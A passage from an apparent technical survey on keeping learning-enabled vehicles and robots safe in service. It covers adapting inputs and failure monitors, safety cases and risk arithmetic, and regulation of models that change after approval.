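Engineers can also correct a model's input instead of changing the model. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, trained a policy to choose a sequence of image adjustments, such as stretching the contrast, that brings a batch of corrupted images closer to the training data. The policy bases its choices on the batch's average brightness, spread of brightness and entropy. Its reward depends on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of images would have to move to match another, and a penalty discourages adjustments that alter the images too much.

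The method stops when the distance has fallen to a set fraction of its starting value, or when an adjustment no longer reduces it enough. Suppose each adjustment must cut the distance by more than 10%. If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 5, then 4.9, the method keeps the first two adjustments and drops the third. It also stops if a small classifier predicts that a shorter distance would not mean better accuracy for images like these. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the method raised classifiers' average accuracy by up to 14.2%.

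In *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee and Lin present the correction alongside their group's safety forecasts, as an alternative to systems that abstain when they detect a shift. It appeals to safety engineers because the perception model remains exactly the one that passed its tests. But no correction can restore a pedestrian completely hidden by fog, and the method needs a whole batch of images before it can choose an adjustment. The policy that makes this choice was also trained on artificial corruptions, in the hope that it would transfer to unseen ones. A monitor for unusual inputs should use the original image, because the corrected one is meant to look normal.

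### Asking an expert

An expert can supply the right answer when a model's own predictions would only reinforce its error. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues train several models on recordings of expert driving and use each one to score the possible plans. Suppose three models rate plan A at −1, −1 and −9 and plan B at −4, −5 and −4, where higher is better. Plan A has the better average, but one model's score marks it as very unlike expert driving. A cautious planner compares the worst scores and picks B. The adaptive version asks a human driver when the models' scores differ widely, and updates the models with the driver's response.

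This has the same time limit as any handover, so it suits a car that can wait, or a test drive with an expert already at the wheel. Like any ensemble, it also misses errors that all its models share.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot arms, addresses when to query an expert to improve a VLA policy. It is named after DAgger, in which experts label the situations a policy encounters and engineers add these to the training data. According to Jadhav and colleagues, TimelyDAgger adapts its takeover threshold using the expert's feedback, while another system, ARMADA, adjusts its threshold after missed failures and false alarms.

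A robot that asks for help only when its uncertainty is high collects no corrections for its confident mistakes. Operators can collect some of these corrections by having a person review a random sample of all runs, say one in 50.

### Refitting a failure monitor from outcomes

Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), which Jadhav and colleagues introduced in November 2026, adapts the failure monitor and leaves the robot's policy unchanged. It needs only a record of whether each run succeeded, not an expert.

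Before deployment, engineers train a small network on the VLA model's internal features to predict whether a run will fail. In simulation they used 140 runs for this and 60 more to set the first threshold. The network's hidden layers then stay fixed. At each step they produce a list z of 130 numbers, including the share of the time limit that has passed, and the monitor's score is a weighted sum of them, θ · z. Only the weights θ change in service. Apart from two small terms, SFF chooses them after each run to minimise

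Σ (y − θ · z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

where y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and θ₀ holds the original weights. The sum covers all runs so far, and each run counts equally however long it lasted. The second term, the anchor, keeps θ near θ₀ until enough outcomes have arrived.

Suppose the only feature measures how much the gripper shakes, and its original weight is 0.5. After a change of task, the gripper shakes in every run (z = 1) but the runs succeed (y = 0), so the weight should fall to zero. The formula gives θ = 0.5a/(n + a) after n such runs. With a = 10, the weight is 0.45 after one run and 0.25 after ten. With a = 100, it is still 0.45 after ten.

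SFF adjusts its alarm threshold only after successes, using the adaptive conformal rule from the section on thresholds. It does not need to store old runs. It took about 2 milliseconds on one processor core of a small robot computer each time the policy planned new movements.

Jadhav and colleagues compared SFF with the same monitor left unchanged and with one that retrained on recent runs whenever a statistical test detected a change. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful runs of the same task, measured from the 21st run after each change in conditions.

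| Simulated tasks | Unchanged monitor | Reset after a detected change | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 70.7% | 65.6% | 73.6% |
| Ten tasks in one kitchen | 69.8% | 67.2% | 74.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 78.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Spatial tasks, new starting scenes | 71.9% | 67.1% | 75.2% |
| Spatial tasks, another policy | 66.3% | 63.2% | 65.6% |

SFF did better than the unchanged monitor in four of the five sets, by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the main test, shown in the first row, the 95% interval for the gain just reaches zero. On the kitchen tasks, SFF still scored below the 81% that the Mahalanobis distance reached in the earlier comparison.

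Resetting made the monitor worse in every set, the opposite of what Press and colleagues found for test-time adaptation. The results differ because a model that trains on its own guesses accumulates errors that a reset clears, while SFF learns from true outcomes, which a reset discards. Even when Jadhav and colleagues gave SFF the exact times when conditions changed and restored only θ₀, its AUROC fell by 2 to 9 points.

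They also tested SFF in the replay of 434 real-robot runs described earlier, in which the task or policy version switches without notice.

| Policy | Runs | Unchanged monitor | Full reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 49.2% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| pi0.5 | 120 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| pi0 | 149 | 58.1% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 51.7% | 60.5% | 66.6% |
| Average | 434 | 53.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% |

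The improvement from 53.6% to 65.6% is real progress for a monitor that was close to guessing, but SFF still distinguishes failures from successes poorly. Given one failed and one successful run of the same task, it scores the failed run higher about two times in three. The improvement also comes too late for the most dangerous period, the first ten runs after a switch, when both monitors were at 53%. SFF did better only by runs 21 to 30, with 71% against 51%. Before any switch, it was worse than the unchanged monitor (56% against 62%), because a few new outcomes mostly added noise.

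Nobody has yet reported SFF running live on a robot. The tests replayed recorded runs, so an alarm could not change what the robot did. The monitor was also given the length of each task's longest recorded run, which it would not know in advance on a live robot. The main tests assumed that every run's outcome was recorded correctly and available immediately. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes in the real-robot data, the AUROC fell by 3.6 points. It fell by 6 points when half the outcomes were missing and by 2.1 when all of them came five runs late. Success is harder to record when a robot folds towels for customers with different standards than when it puts a block in a box.

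### Retraining the robot policy itself

A better monitor predicts more failures but doesn't prevent them, so companies also use deployment data to improve the policy. Physical Intelligence, which developed pi0.5, did this with a version of its pi0.6 model in *a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Jadhav and colleagues describe the method as reinforcement learning on deployment data, where engineers use the outcomes to retrain a value function between rounds.

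A value function estimates, from the current situation, how well a run will end. It helps identify which movement caused a failure, which the outcome alone doesn't show. If the estimated chance of success falls from 80% before a robot grasps a cup to 30% afterwards, the grasp was probably the mistake, and training can make such grasps less likely even though the run's only label was "failed". The estimate can also serve as a failure monitor, since a low value predicts a bad outcome.

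Retraining in rounds is slower than updating after every run, as SFF does, but it lets engineers test a finished policy before releasing it. Sirius-Fleet also retrains in rounds, using data from human interventions to update both the policy and its failure predictors.

Because the monitor's inputs are the policy's features, a team that releases a new policy should refit the monitor and set a new threshold in the same release.

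### When to adapt, what to freeze and when to reset

The evidence supports adaptation in service only in a narrow form. An engineer could decide as follows.

1. **Check that the condition will last.** Adaptation cannot replace the fallback, because the system is at its worst just after the change. It pays off only if the system can keep operating safely in the meantime and the condition outlasts the learning. SFF needed about 20 runs, so it could help an arm with a worn gripper that does 100 runs a day, but not one that changes task every ten runs. A fog bank that clears in ten minutes calls for slower driving, not a new model.

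2. **Use the most trustworthy signal available.** With reliable outcomes, refit the last layer of the monitor. With expert corrections, save them for the next round of retraining unless the vehicle can wait while it learns. With neither, correct the image or replace the normalisation statistics, using batches that cover varied scenes. Minimising entropy comes last, and on a vehicle it should begin in shadow mode, where the adapted model's output controls nothing.

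3. **Freeze everything else.** The fallback, the switch and the monitor for unusual inputs should not learn from the same signal as the model they guard, or one bad signal could mislead all of them. The original model should stay on board for comparison. The adjustable part should also be small enough to record. UniAD has about 30,000 adjustable values, or roughly 120 kilobytes, so a car could save them after each accepted update, and investigators could later reconstruct the model that was driving.

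4. **Match the reset to the signal.** A model that learns from its own predictions should return to its original weights at the end of each trip, and sooner if its predictions concentrate on a few classes. It should also return if it does worse than the original on a small set of labelled images stored on board, which should include fog and darkness as well as clear days. A monitor that learns from true outcomes should keep what it has learned when conditions change. Its original weights can score every run in parallel at almost no cost, and the operator can go back to them if they rank the last 50 runs clearly better. A small difference means little, since 50 runs may include only ten failures.

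5. **Test any change that is to stay.** If an adapted setting still helps after several trips, engineers can put it into the next version and take that version through the normal release tests. Until then, each vehicle's changes should expire, so that a fleet of 1,000 cars does not turn into 1,000 different models that nobody has tested.

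## Building the safety case for a system that monitors itself and changes

Before a self-monitoring vehicle goes into service, someone has to judge whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. A safety case sets out that evidence as a tree. It divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city", into narrower claims until each rests on a test result, a calculation or a stated assumption. Rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

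### The claims a reviewer should find

The University of York publishes two guides that contain template safety arguments. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers whole vehicles. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single learned component, such as a pedestrian detector.

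The argument in SACE has one branch for operation inside the stated conditions and another for operation outside them. One example of the outside branch is a car that meets a flash flood. For the flooded-road monitor specified earlier, a reviewer should find these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers deep water on the planned path | Hazard analysis and the written requirement | Other dangers on the same road, such as an open manhole |
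| It misses at most 1 in 100 encounters | About 300 varied test encounters without a miss | Proof that staged water resembles real floods |
| The car can still stop safely when the alarm comes | Stopping distances for each speed and road surface | Worn tyres, or a lorry close behind |
| False alarms cause less harm than the monitor prevents | Records of needless stops and what followed them | Harm to others, such as a blocked ambulance |
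| The remaining risk is acceptable | A list of uncovered hazards with estimated rates | Hazards that nobody listed |

The claim about stopping safely is easy to get wrong when the fallback is a human driver. SACE cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 40 mph a car covers more than 600 metres in that time, so a driver's reaction time alone is not enough evidence for the claim.

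The outside branch also needs evidence that the vehicle recognises the limit of its operating conditions. Under SACE, developers examine what happens as the vehicle approaches and crosses the limit in either direction. In each case, they ask whether the vehicle could recognise this too early, too late or incorrectly, and whether it could keep that assessment for too long or too short a time. Because sensors are noisy and slow, the vehicle may have to use a tighter limit than the official one. For example, a drone cleared for winds of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its maximum.

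AMLAS requires engineers to log the errors they expect the learned component to make, based on their tests. The safety argument must then show that the system would detect and respond acceptably to any of these errors that could violate a safety requirement.

Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), written before ISO published the specification, describes it as industry-specific guidance on safety-related functions that use machine learning. The paper takes that scope as a sign of the importance of arguing safety in an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases.

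### Multiplying out the remaining risk

The claims about misses and fallbacks combine into an estimate of how often harm will still occur:

r = h × p × (m + (1 − m) × b)

Here h is how often the hazardous condition arises per hour, p is the probability that the model fails in it, m is the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and b is the share of fallbacks that fail after an alarm. Suppose the condition arises 0.001 times per hour, the model fails in it half the time, the monitor misses 10% of the failures, and 5% of fallbacks fail. Then

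r = 0.001 × 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 7.25 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one harmful event in 14,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about five a week. Without the monitor, it would have five a day.

The formula also shows which improvement would reduce the rate of harm most. A perfect fallback would reduce it to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, while halving the monitor's misses would reduce it to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The rate is proportional to h, which is often the least certain of the four numbers. If the condition is three times as common as the engineers assumed, the rate of harm is also three times as high.

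False alarms add risk, because a car that stops needlessly in traffic may be hit from behind. If one needless stop in 1,000 ends in a harmful event, one false alarm per 100 hours adds 1 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour, far fewer than the monitor prevents. At one false alarm every 2.3 hours, needless stops cause as many harmful events as the monitor prevents. These events may be less serious, such as a dented bumper rather than a pedestrian's death, so the safety case should estimate severity as well as frequency.

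### When the model and the monitor fail together

The miss rate m is the share of the model's failures that the monitor misses. Testers often measure instead the share of all hazardous encounters in which the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose they stage 100 encounters, the model fails in 50, and the monitor raises no alarm in 10. If the misses are unrelated to the model's failures, about five of them fall among the 50, and m is about 10%. If glare causes both, all ten may fall among the 50, and m could be 20%. Glare can also impair the fallback if it needs the camera to find a place to pull over.

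| Case | Failures missed | Fallbacks that fail | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 10% | 5% | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Glare affects model and monitor | 20% | 5% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Glare affects the fallback too | 20% | 50% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No monitor | – | – | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the third row, harm is four times as frequent as the simple multiplication predicts, though the monitor's overall test score has not changed.

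Shared training data can have the same effect even when the camera works properly. If the training images contain mislabelled pedestrians, the model learns the mistake and the monitor learns to treat such images as normal. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish monitors built into a model from external ones that act independently of it. But an external monitor by their definition may still read the model's input or internal values, so running the monitor as separate software does not prove that it and the model will fail for different reasons.

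A second monitor helps less if it misses failures for the same reasons as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would both miss 1% of them if their misses were independent. But if half of each monitor's misses come from one cause that defeats both, they would both miss more than 5%.

Repeated measurements have the same weakness. In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is required to be right 80% of the time but cannot achieve this in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. A majority vote over five independent frames would raise 80% to 94%, but successive camera frames are rarely independent.

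Under SACE, the surrounding safety process should include a search for common causes of failure at every level of the design. Engineers can list everything that the model, monitor and fallback share, such as sensors, data, computers and power supplies, then disturb each item and record what all three do. They should also measure m directly, by counting only runs in which the model failed. If the model fails in half of the hazardous runs, they need about 600 hazardous runs to observe 300 failures. A sensor that the model does not use, like the GPS on the taxiing aircraft described earlier, removes one shared cause.

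### Evidence about a version that no longer runs

Suppose a team completes its 300 test encounters without a miss, and the perception model then adapts to a week of fog. The test results describe the old version, which the car no longer runs. The monitor's results are also out of date, even if the monitor hasn't changed, because it has to catch the model's errors, and those are now different.

One approach is to freeze the model and retest every release. AMLAS fits this approach because it focuses on models trained before deployment, and its deployment stage is repeated for each update. However, much of the work may have to be redone. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process, and a new release may affect many of them. A company that releases software every two weeks and stages 300 test encounters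 each time must stage 7,800 a year. The car also cannot adapt between releases.

Alternatively, the reviewer can approve in advance a range within which parameters may change. This suits a drone controller with a few force coefficients, where a stability proof can cover every permitted value. Without a proof, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Three coefficients have eight combinations of highest and lowest values, ten have 1,024, and the worst combination may lie between those extremes. Testing a driving network with 30,000 adjustable values this way is impossible. A narrow range is easier to justify but may exclude the setting the vehicle needs. A learned controller in a Simplex design needs no such range, because the safety argument depends on the switch and the backup.

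The remaining option is to let the vehicle change, then update the safety argument using operating data. This approach can handle changes nobody planned for, but the data arrive only after the vehicle has been exposed to the new risk.

A company could combine the three approaches, for example by freezing the perception model between releases, letting the controller's coefficients change within a proven range, and using operating data to check the assumptions behind both. Some of these choices depend on the law, which the next section covers.

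### Updating the argument from operating data

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which connect the claims in a safety case to measurements from the system in service, so that a bad measurement leads to a change in the argument or the system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a calculation of how much the risk has changed. The calculation is meant to detect practical drift, where operators relax one protection after another because nothing has gone wrong.

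Their invented example is an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. One of its protections disengages the network when its position estimate is bad. In development, this worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging, to get more traffic through the runway. In the next ten taxi operations, the protection fails four times by the original standard. Denney and Pai add the new counts to the old:

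(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

They also raise the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%, since the protection was needed in those four operations. The calculated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category. When the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved level, and the risk is now unacceptable even though the aircraft may never have left the runway.

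Adding the old and new counts together is the weak point. In service, the protection worked in 60% of operations, but including the 32 earlier tests raises the estimate to 71%. If the true rate has become 60%, the estimate will take about 200 more operations like these to fall to 62%. The earlier tests were run on a system that disengaged sooner, so they should be given less weight, or none. Denney and Pai's separate limit of two failures in ten operations reacts faster, since four failures exceed it immediately.

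UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case, which is false if the measurement crosses the threshold. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as the number of uncertain classifications, can give a warning before those outcomes occur.

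Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried a leading indicator in a driving simulator. The claim was that a detector reliably finds traffic cones at roadworks. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good results and s bad ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

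In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. Herd and Heinemann added some uncertainty because the test images might not be representative. During the simulated drive, they counted a frame as bad if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones, and updated the claim after every ten frames.

Ordinary counting would react too slowly. Adding two bad frames and eight good ones to 2,440 earlier results would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. The update rule therefore also moves some belief into disbelief whenever a window contains bad frames. In the simulation, belief fell as soon as the detector missed several partly hidden cones, then recovered slowly. The belief value is therefore useful as a trigger for action, but it no longer estimates how often the detector works.

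The simulator provided the true position of every cone, which is not available to a car on the road. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that correct answers are often unavailable in service, so operators use shifts in the inputs or predictions as substitutes. These substitutes have the same weakness as the novelty monitors described earlier.

An indicator that counts the monitor's alarms can also mislead, because every failure the monitor misses counts as a good result and raises confidence in it. A company needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the vehicle's own judgement, such as a person's review of randomly chosen drives or a comparison with a better sensor on a few cars.

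A falling confidence value should not directly control the vehicle. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building and checking assurance cases, limits the automatic check to reporting whether the argument still holds. The vehicle can use that report to return to a safe state. Herd and Heinemann suggest that staff act only when a drop in confidence persists, for example by adding human oversight or retraining the model.

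### Releasing a new version

A new release usually has to pass a regression set, a collection of past failures and important ordinary cases. Engineers should compare the new version with the old one case by case, because the total number of errors can hide new ones. If the old version misses 100 pedestrians, and the new one finds 40 of those but misses 30 others, the total falls to 90, but the 30 new misses may all be people in wheelchairs. The set also needs fresh variations of each old failure, since a model can learn the recorded cases without learning the general rule. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after a software update meant to fix that fault.

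The next step is to run the new version in the background while the old one stays in control. AMLAS calls this shadow deployment and lists it among the ways to test a component in its real environment. Staff can review the moments when the two versions' outputs differ, and the monitor can collect scores for a new threshold. But the new version's decisions are never carried out, so the test cannot show their effects. For example, if the new version would have braked later, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted.

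A staged rollout then gives the new version control of a few cars. Suppose a bad release raises the rate of harmful events tenfold, to about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Ten cars driving ten hours a day would need about 43 days to have a 95% chance of at least one harmful event. The whole fleet of 1,000 would need less than half a day, but would have about seven harmful events a day. A small first stage therefore limits the damage but provides little evidence about rare harm. To learn much within a week, the company must track more common signs, such as hard braking, alarms and requests for remote help, and decide in advance which values will stop the rollout.

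Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if the company has kept the old model together with its matching monitor, threshold and settings. It should happen while the car is parked. Rollback also brings back the previous version's faults. For example, if the new release had corrected the response to floods, the company must keep cars away from flood-prone roads after the rollback.

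Every change of model also requires new tests of the monitor, even when the model has clearly improved. In the earlier example without shared causes, the model failed in 50 of 100 hazardous encounters and the monitor missed five of those failures. If a new model corrects 25 of the failures that the monitor used to catch, the monitor still misses five, which is now 20% of the remaining 25. An engineer who kept the old figure of 10% would calculate 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour. The correct figure is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, so halving the model's failures has reduced the rate of harmful events by only 17%.

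### What critics say such arguments cannot show

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects the main criticisms of assurance cases. Writers get little guidance on how to build a convincing argument, and they tend to look for evidence that confirms their claims. The finished case depends on a regulatory culture in which someone challenges it, and it often expresses uncertainty poorly.

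Later work only partly addresses these complaints. The York guides supply the missing structure, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. For example, a claim about a monitor in a car with radar may be false for a car with only cameras. Indicators and belief values make uncertainty more explicit, but *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) still lists continuing confidence in the safety measures as a challenge for dynamic cases.

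The structure of a safety case cannot reveal a hazard that everyone has overlooked. SACE acknowledges that developers can analyse only the features of the outside environment that they can imagine. An argument whose top-level claim is a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ therefore covers only the hazards it lists. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves safety management after deployment to other guidance.

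Confirmation bias is easier to counter. In 2023 work summarised by Herd and Heinemann, Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy have engineers write down what would refute each claim and then monitor for it. For example, the claim that a car stops before deep water would be refuted if the car drove through deep water without detecting it. The car's own alarms cannot reveal this, but the company could compare the car's routes with the city's flood reports after each storm.

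## What regulators let a system change after approval

Regulators distinguish between a model that stays fixed after approval and one that keeps learning in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls the first "learned AI" and the second "learning AI". A company may retrain learned AI on data collected in service, but each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies. Learning AI may produce a new version many times a second, so nobody can assure each one separately, and the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself.

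Most rules in force in December 2026 are written for a fixed model. They set out how a company may replace that model, but few cover a model that changes while the vehicle is moving.

### Aircraft

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require the designer of a system, whatever its technology, to show that it performs its intended function and that its failures cause no unacceptable hazard. The methods for showing this are less settled. In ordinary aviation software, engineers can trace each part of the design back to a requirement, but they can't do this with thousands of network weights.

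If conditions in service move outside the range the designer considered, the manufacturer handles this under the same continued-safety programme as for any other system. The FAA sees frequent retraining as an opportunity, because data from service reveal faults quickly, but also as a challenge, because having to check each update limits how often a company can release one.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap still treats learning in flight as a research topic. A system that learns in flight could learn something wrong and become worse than the version that passed its tests, so the FAA suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. It wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first and considers small drones ideal for this. The roadmap creates no new legal duties, and for now the FAA decides project by project what evidence it needs.

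EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published a concept paper on machine learning systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work together with one (Level 2). The guidance covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions, monitor whether inputs stay within them, and consider a conventional backup. A delivery drone that makes its own decisions goes beyond both levels.

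EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with proposal NPA 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that drone makers and operators also had three months to comment. The proposal also covers only Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would fit the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. Neither proposal binds a manufacturer until the EU adopts it.

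### Software updates to cars

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves each type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, has governed later changes to the software since January 2021. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess three things:

- whether it changes anything in the documents on which the approval rests
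- whether the old test results no longer cover the updated car
- whether it changes a function in a way that affects the approval

If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. It must also record every update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, and confirmation that the new software passed its tests. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation.

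The regulation defines an update as a package that brings the software to a new version, including changes to its settings. A model that adjusts its own weights on the road receives no package, so nothing prompts the manufacturer to make the three assessments.

UN working groups have discussed this problem for years. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from a database of documents on vehicle rules, records the view that any new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs its own approval. The carmakers' international association, OICA, agreed. In 2023 an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised considering a general ban on AI learning while a vehicle is in use, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A draft resolution later that year recommended that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions "without resuming certification", as quoted by GlobalAutoRegs.

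In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed the opposite approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, without having to re-approve each model update. This could speed up releases considerably, but it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad development process. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for such audits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) records that the UN group on AI was still working on definitions and a collection of use cases in January 2026.

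### Rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force in about a month. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the European Union's own approval rules for such systems.

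Regulation 185 requires a safety case, a safety management system and a data recorder. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the car drives at least as safely as a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel set of rules for countries that use a different UN agreement also requires monitoring and reporting after deployment. Because neither set of rules depends on a single test at approval, both are better suited to software that changes every few weeks.

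In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer must report a failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (the UN texts' term for what engineers often call a minimal risk condition), but not a stop in an unsafe place. A car that stops in the middle of a flooded junction, as some of Waymo's may have done, would then not count as a failure of the fallback, although other reporting duties might cover it.

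Governments were already proposing changes in October. The European Commission suggested an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Britain suggested that rules might specify what a car must do when expected remote help doesn't arrive. Both would apply to an event like San Francisco's power cut. Japan wants to examine single-network driving systems separately because investigators may be unable to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs lists the British and Japanese papers among the plans for the regulation's second phase.

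Britain is also building a national system on top of the UN rules. Its Vehicle Certification Agency already applies Regulation 156, as the agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for cars that drive themselves and makes a named company responsible for how they drive. The government must monitor how authorised cars perform on the road, and can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, an update that passes Regulation 156's checks could still lead to a suspension if the cars then drive badly.

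The United States does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect. A company can therefore release a safety fix immediately, but it can release a bad update just as quickly. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with planned chapters on work zones, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period ends in July 2027.

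### Robots and the EU's AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with learning more directly than the vehicle rules do. It covers machines such as factory robots and mostly leaves cars and aircraft to other laws. An independent body must assess any machine that has a safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. This applies even if the manufacturer could certify an ordinary machine itself.

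The regulation allows some learning in use. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and operators must always be able to correct it. Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems must stay available for a year. The regulation is less clear on whether a model trained by machine learning and then frozen counts as "self-evolving".

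The EU's AI Act has a more general rule. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which is a change that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a delivery robot that avoids a street after one bad trip may never collect the data that would show the street is safe.

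An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for choosing job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU laws, but regulators must take its technical requirements into account when they write future vehicle and aviation rules. These requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, and include the duty to control feedback loops. The exemption for changes determined in advance is in another section. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Section 2 requirements, so aviation rules could include the Act's restrictions on learning systems without the exemption that makes learning workable.

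### Approving a change before it happens

Medical regulation has the most developed method for approving future changes. Since a law of December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA guidance describes three parts, shown here with an invented plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans:

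| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change and the performance expected after it | Retrain the model to read images from two more types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and way of releasing the update | Test on 500 new scans from five hospitals; find at least 92% of strokes on every scanner |
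| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Better results on new scanners; possible loss of accuracy on old ones |

If the retrained model finds 90% of strokes, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer would need a new application to extend the software to brain tumours, because the device must keep its approved purpose. Changes can be automatic and can differ between devices to suit local conditions. A plan can therefore, in principle, cover a model that adapts at one hospital, but the developer would have to define the tests and limits in advance.

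The pass mark for updates must be set against a fixed reference, such as the version that the regulator originally approved. If each update may instead be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 95% to 85% even though every one of them passed. The manufacturer also needs fresh test data, because a team that reuses the same 500 scans will gradually fit its model to them.

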